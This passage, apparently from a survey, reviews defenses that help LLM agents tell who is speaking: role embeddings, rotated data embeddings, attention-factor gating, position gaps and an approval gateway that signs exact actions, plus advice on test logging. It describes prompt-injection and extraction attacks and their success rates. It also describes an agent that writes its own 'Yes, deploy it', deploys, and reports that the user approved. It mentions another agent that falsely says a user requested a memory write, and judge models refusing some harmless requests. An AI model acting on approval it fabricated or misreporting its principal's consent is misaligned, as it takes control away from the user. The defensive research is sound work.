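- *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* ranks the platform's rules, the developer's prompt, settings for each user, the user's message, and data or tool output. Five levels give ten pairs that the model has to order correctly.
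- *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a privilege number to any stretch of text, so that a user's request and an article pasted below it could have different ranks. The numbers are ordinary text, so a harness would have to stop web pages from supplying their own.

Wang and colleagues, and later Ye and colleagues, suspect that such training teaches models to spot attacks rather than to identify who is speaking. The OpenAI results partly counter this suspicion, because the gains carried over to kinds of attack not used in training, including fake system messages that gave authority to the attacker. The model had therefore learned more than particular wordings.

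To keep the scoring simple, Guo and colleagues put the conflicting instruction only in the lower-priority role in IH-Challenge. A model can therefore do well by recognising attempts to override a rule, without checking which role they come from. Wang and colleagues moved the override into the system message, and the GPT-3.5 model with hierarchy training failed that test. The main IH-Challenge results don't include it.

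Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, say that frontier models still often violate the instruction hierarchy. Their method needs no training and works while the model runs, strengthening the stored internal values for privileged parts of the prompt and weakening those for conflicting parts. In controlled conflicts between roles, it raised compliance with the higher role from under 18% to as much as 92% in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It works only if the software can identify which parts are privileged.

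### Marking every token with its role

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "deploy" has the same embedding in Dana's message as in a stranger's comment, so the model has to use context to tell who wrote it. Several teams have tried encoding the writer's role in each token instead.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list of numbers that depends only on the role:

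e = E_token[x] + E_role[r]

Here x is the token and r is one of four roles: system, user, data or the model's own output. The model learns the four role vectors during fine-tuning, which adds only 16,384 parameters when embeddings have 4,096 numbers. On two sets of tests, average robustness rose by up to 15.75 and 18.68 percentage points. The models had 8 and 13 billion parameters, and every test conversation was a single exchange.

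Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, found that adding a vector gave no consistent benefit in their own tests, and that its effect faded in later layers. They rotate the embedding instead. The software first labels each token as instruction or data, according to where it came from. The model looks up the usual embedding and leaves it alone if the token is part of an instruction. If the token is data, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

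(a, b) → (−b, a)

If the embedding of "deploy" began with 0.3 and −0.8, it would keep those values in Dana's request and begin with 0.8 and 0.3 in the comment. The rotation preserves the embedding's length and adds no parameters. The rest of the network is unchanged, but it wasn't trained on rotated embeddings, so it needs fine-tuning to process them. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions, none of them attacks.

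The researchers then planted an unrelated instruction in either part of the input to test whether the model carried it out only when it was in the instruction part. Rotation raised this separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with the same models using ordinary delimiters. The average success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of text tasks, but only from 45% to 36% on another. When the researchers gave the planted instruction unrotated embeddings, the model carried it out almost twice as often, so the rotation itself caused some of the improvement.

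The method showed clear drawbacks when *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to gpt-oss-20b. The retrained model completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, because it seldom produced usable tool calls. On a set of hard exam questions, it did as well as the original model when the prompt contained only the question, but fell from 68% to 52% when the prompt included five worked examples. Shilov and colleagues suspect that retraining the whole model on single exchanges overfitted it to that format.

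Shilov and colleagues' method does not change the model's weights. A transformer contains many attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The method gives each head a learned factor between 0 and 1 for each kind of source, and multiplies the head's attention to that source by the factor. A head that helps the model follow instructions can then give almost no attention to a web page, while other heads attend to it normally.

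This takes 18,432 parameters in gpt-oss-20b. The score with five worked examples stayed at 67%. The best attacks from a model trained to write injections succeeded 97% of the time against the original model, 85% after SecAlign's injection training, and 10% with the new factors. An attacker who could see inside the model still reached a 50% success rate, but needed about three times as much computation.

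*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) also keeps the model frozen. The harness marks a stretch of text, and small trained networks adjust the model's activations only there. Because the harness sets the marks, nothing typed into a page can create or remove one. On Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate of injections in AgentDojo fell from 12.8% to zero, and performance on benign tasks stayed within a point of the original. In a test, the model could still quote all 500 marked passages exactly. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 items, and on 14% after the overlay was trained further.

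A simpler method is to mark the speaker with position numbers. Wang and colleagues left a gap in the numbering between the system message and the user's text. When they skipped 512 numbers, Llama-3-8B resisted one kind of attempt to extract the system prompt 62% of the time, compared with 33% after the same fine-tuning without a gap. Its resistance to attempts to take over the task rose only from 33% to 37%, and its resistance on another extraction test fell from 90% to 85%. Ordinary accuracy barely changed.

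| Method | Mark | Largest model in these tests | Does it mark the model's own words differently from the user's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Vector added to each token | 13 billion parameters | Yes |
| Zverev and colleagues | Rotated embedding | 13 billion; about 20 billion in the retest | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Gap in position numbers | 9 billion | No |
| Shilov and colleagues | Factors on attention | 70 billion | No, in the usual setting |
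| Penman | Adjusted activations | 9 billion | No |

None of these tests used a leading closed model, and outside researchers can't make such changes to a model without its weights. The largest model tested was Llama-3.3-70B, which current models have long since surpassed.

The last column matters for fabricated approvals. Most of these methods separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Shilov and colleagues usually count both the user's text and the model's own output as trusted. If Dana's agent wrote "Yes, deploy it", their method would let the model read that sentence at full strength. Wu and colleagues give the model's output its own vector, but they tested it only against outside attacks and in single exchanges, so it is unknown whether it would stop an agent from mistaking its own words for Dana's.

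### Keeping the record outside the model

All the methods so far make a correct reading more likely. The software around the model, called the harness, can also store who sent each message as data that the model can read but not write. When Dana types a message, the harness logs her account, the channel and the time. When the model generates text, the harness logs it as the model's, even if the text is labeled as someone else's.

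A log of messages still doesn't show what a "yes" covers. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system that ties each approval to one exact action. They took the idea partly from European payment law, under which the code that confirms a transfer is valid only for the amount and payee that the customer saw. Their system extends an earlier one by Kodathala, which links every user message to an identity and checks every tool call against rules that the agent can't read.

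In their design, the agent can't carry out important actions itself. It sends each one to a gateway, a separate program on another machine, which allows it, refuses it or asks the user. If the user has to decide, the gateway writes out the action in a standard form Δ, with every detail included, and computes a digest

h = SHA-256(Δ)

The digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the action changes. The gateway also generates a description of the action from Δ for the user's phone, and any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted. If the user agrees, the phone signs a message containing h and an identifier for this request. The gateway then carries out the stored action once and keeps the signature as a receipt that others can check.

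Suppose Dana's shop used such a gateway, and her agent made the mistake seen in the Claude Code transcripts:

| What happens | What the model's context contains | What the gateway holds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks, "Shall I deploy it?" | Its question | No approval |
| A background notice restarts the model, which writes "Yes, deploy it" | A sentence that the model takes for Dana's | No approval |
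| The agent calls the deployment tool for version 41 | "Dana has approved, deploying now" | A pending request to put version 41 live |
| Dana reads the request on her phone and agrees | No change yet | Her signed approval of version 41 |
| The agent tries again | A report that the release succeeded | A used approval and a receipt |

In the third row, the model's account of what Dana said differs from the gateway's, but the shop is safe because only the gateway can release anything. The agent may treat her agreement as certain and may include it in its explanation, but the gateway doesn't search the conversation for a yes. If Dana refuses or never looks at her phone, version 41 isn't released. If the agent changes a fifth line after she has agreed and asks to release version 42, the gateway rejects the call because the digests differ.

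Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that developers use to run agents. They judged from the code and documentation that none keeps an approval record that an outsider could verify. They could measure the link between approval and action in eight of the runtimes, and in four of those, other software could change the action after the user had approved it.

In scripted trials, approvals that didn't name an exact action always let a changed or repeated action through, while the proposed gateway blocked every such case. The gateway added 3.5 milliseconds to a typical request, excluding network delays and the user's thinking time. In 97 ordinary tasks, it blocked nothing by mistake and asked for approval an average of 0.75 times per task.

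The wording of the request also mattered. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 current language models approve or refuse requests in place of a person. When the models saw only the agent's account of what it was doing, they refused 30% of the requests that departed from the user's task. When they saw the gateway's description, they refused 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained obvious placeholder text, and about 2% when those refusals are left out. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how carefully Dana would read her phone.

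Showing the description on a phone made no measurable difference compared with showing it on the agent's own computer. This isn't very surprising, since none of the experiments tampered with the computer's display. The researchers' main argument for the phone is that it keeps the decision out of reach of anyone who takes over the computer.

### What a correct record cannot fix

The gateway stops the release but doesn't correct the model's error. Dana's agent may still write "approved by Dana" in its progress notes, pass that claim to a subagent, or act on it by editing files that need no approval. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' scenarios, an agent claimed that a user had asked it to save something to memory, then saved it. The write succeeded under every design because the rules allowed such writes without confirmation. The harness could show the model the true record before each step,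 but the model would still have to read it correctly.

The gateway also does not verify whether the action arose from a user's request. The agent supplies that information, and the gateway's description labels it as unverified. Dana's signature proves that she agreed to release version 41, but not that she suggested it.

Correct attribution doesn't stop bad information from getting into the work either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent can refuse every outside instruction and still copy an attacker's data into its tool calls. If a comment on the discussion page gives a false web address for the payment provider, the agent might use that address in its fix without following any instruction from the comment, and Dana would then see an accurate description of a harmful change.

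Knowing who made a request also doesn't settle whether it is a good one. Dana might approve a faulty fix because she is in a hurry. A colleague might ask for more than Dana has allowed, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments. Someone still has to decide what each person may request and write it down, because the gateway can enforce only written limits.

### What a good test would log

A test that records only whether the agent deployed can't show why. For each decision, a good test would log the role labels in the raw request to the model, the model's stated belief about who spoke, and the action it took. Suppose the words "Yes, deploy it" appear once in the conversation:

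| Actual author | Raw role label | Model's answer to "Who said this?" | Action | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Assistant | "Dana" | Deploys | The model misread a correct label |
| The model | Assistant | "I did" | Deploys | The model knew the source and ignored the rule |
| The model | User | "Dana" | Deploys | The harness applied the wrong label |
| The model | Assistant | "Dana" | Waits | The model misread the label, but did no harm this time |
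| Dana | User | "Dana" | Waits | The model was too cautious |

Without the middle columns, the first three rows would look identical, although each failure needs a different fix. In the first, the model needs to perceive roles better; in the second, it needs to follow the ranking better; and in the third, the harness needs repair. The fourth row would be mistaken for a success.

Speaker labels must come from the request itself, not from a readable export like Janus's. The record of an action should come from the system that carried it out. Kodathala and colleagues, for example, counted an action only if it appeared in their record of payments, messages and files, whatever the agent reported.

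The model's belief about who spoke is harder to measure, because asking may prompt it to check. One solution is to copy the conversation just before the decision, ask the question in the copy, and let the original continue. Even then, the answer may not reflect what determines the model's action. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, two models could identify their own messages but played the same part in the guessing game regardless of who had announced it. A good test would also include questions unrelated to the speaker, as the Sydney team's study did, to distinguish confusion about authorship from a general failure to read the text.

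Each sentence should appear, with the same wording, as a message from Dana, from the model, and from another agent, and as text inside a web page. Comparing these versions would show whether the speaker affects the model's decision, as Wang and colleagues' swap tests did for system and user messages. Some of the approvals should be real, because otherwise an agent that never deployed anything would get a perfect score.

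For text from tools, the log needs to record more than whether the model obeyed an embedded instruction. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose tasks produce different outputs depending on whether the model executes the instruction, processes it as data or ignores it. Suppose Dana asks for a summary of a discussion page where one comment says "deploy this now". A good summary might mention that a commenter wants the change released. An agent that left the comment out would pass an ordinary injection test, even though Dana wouldn't learn of the request.
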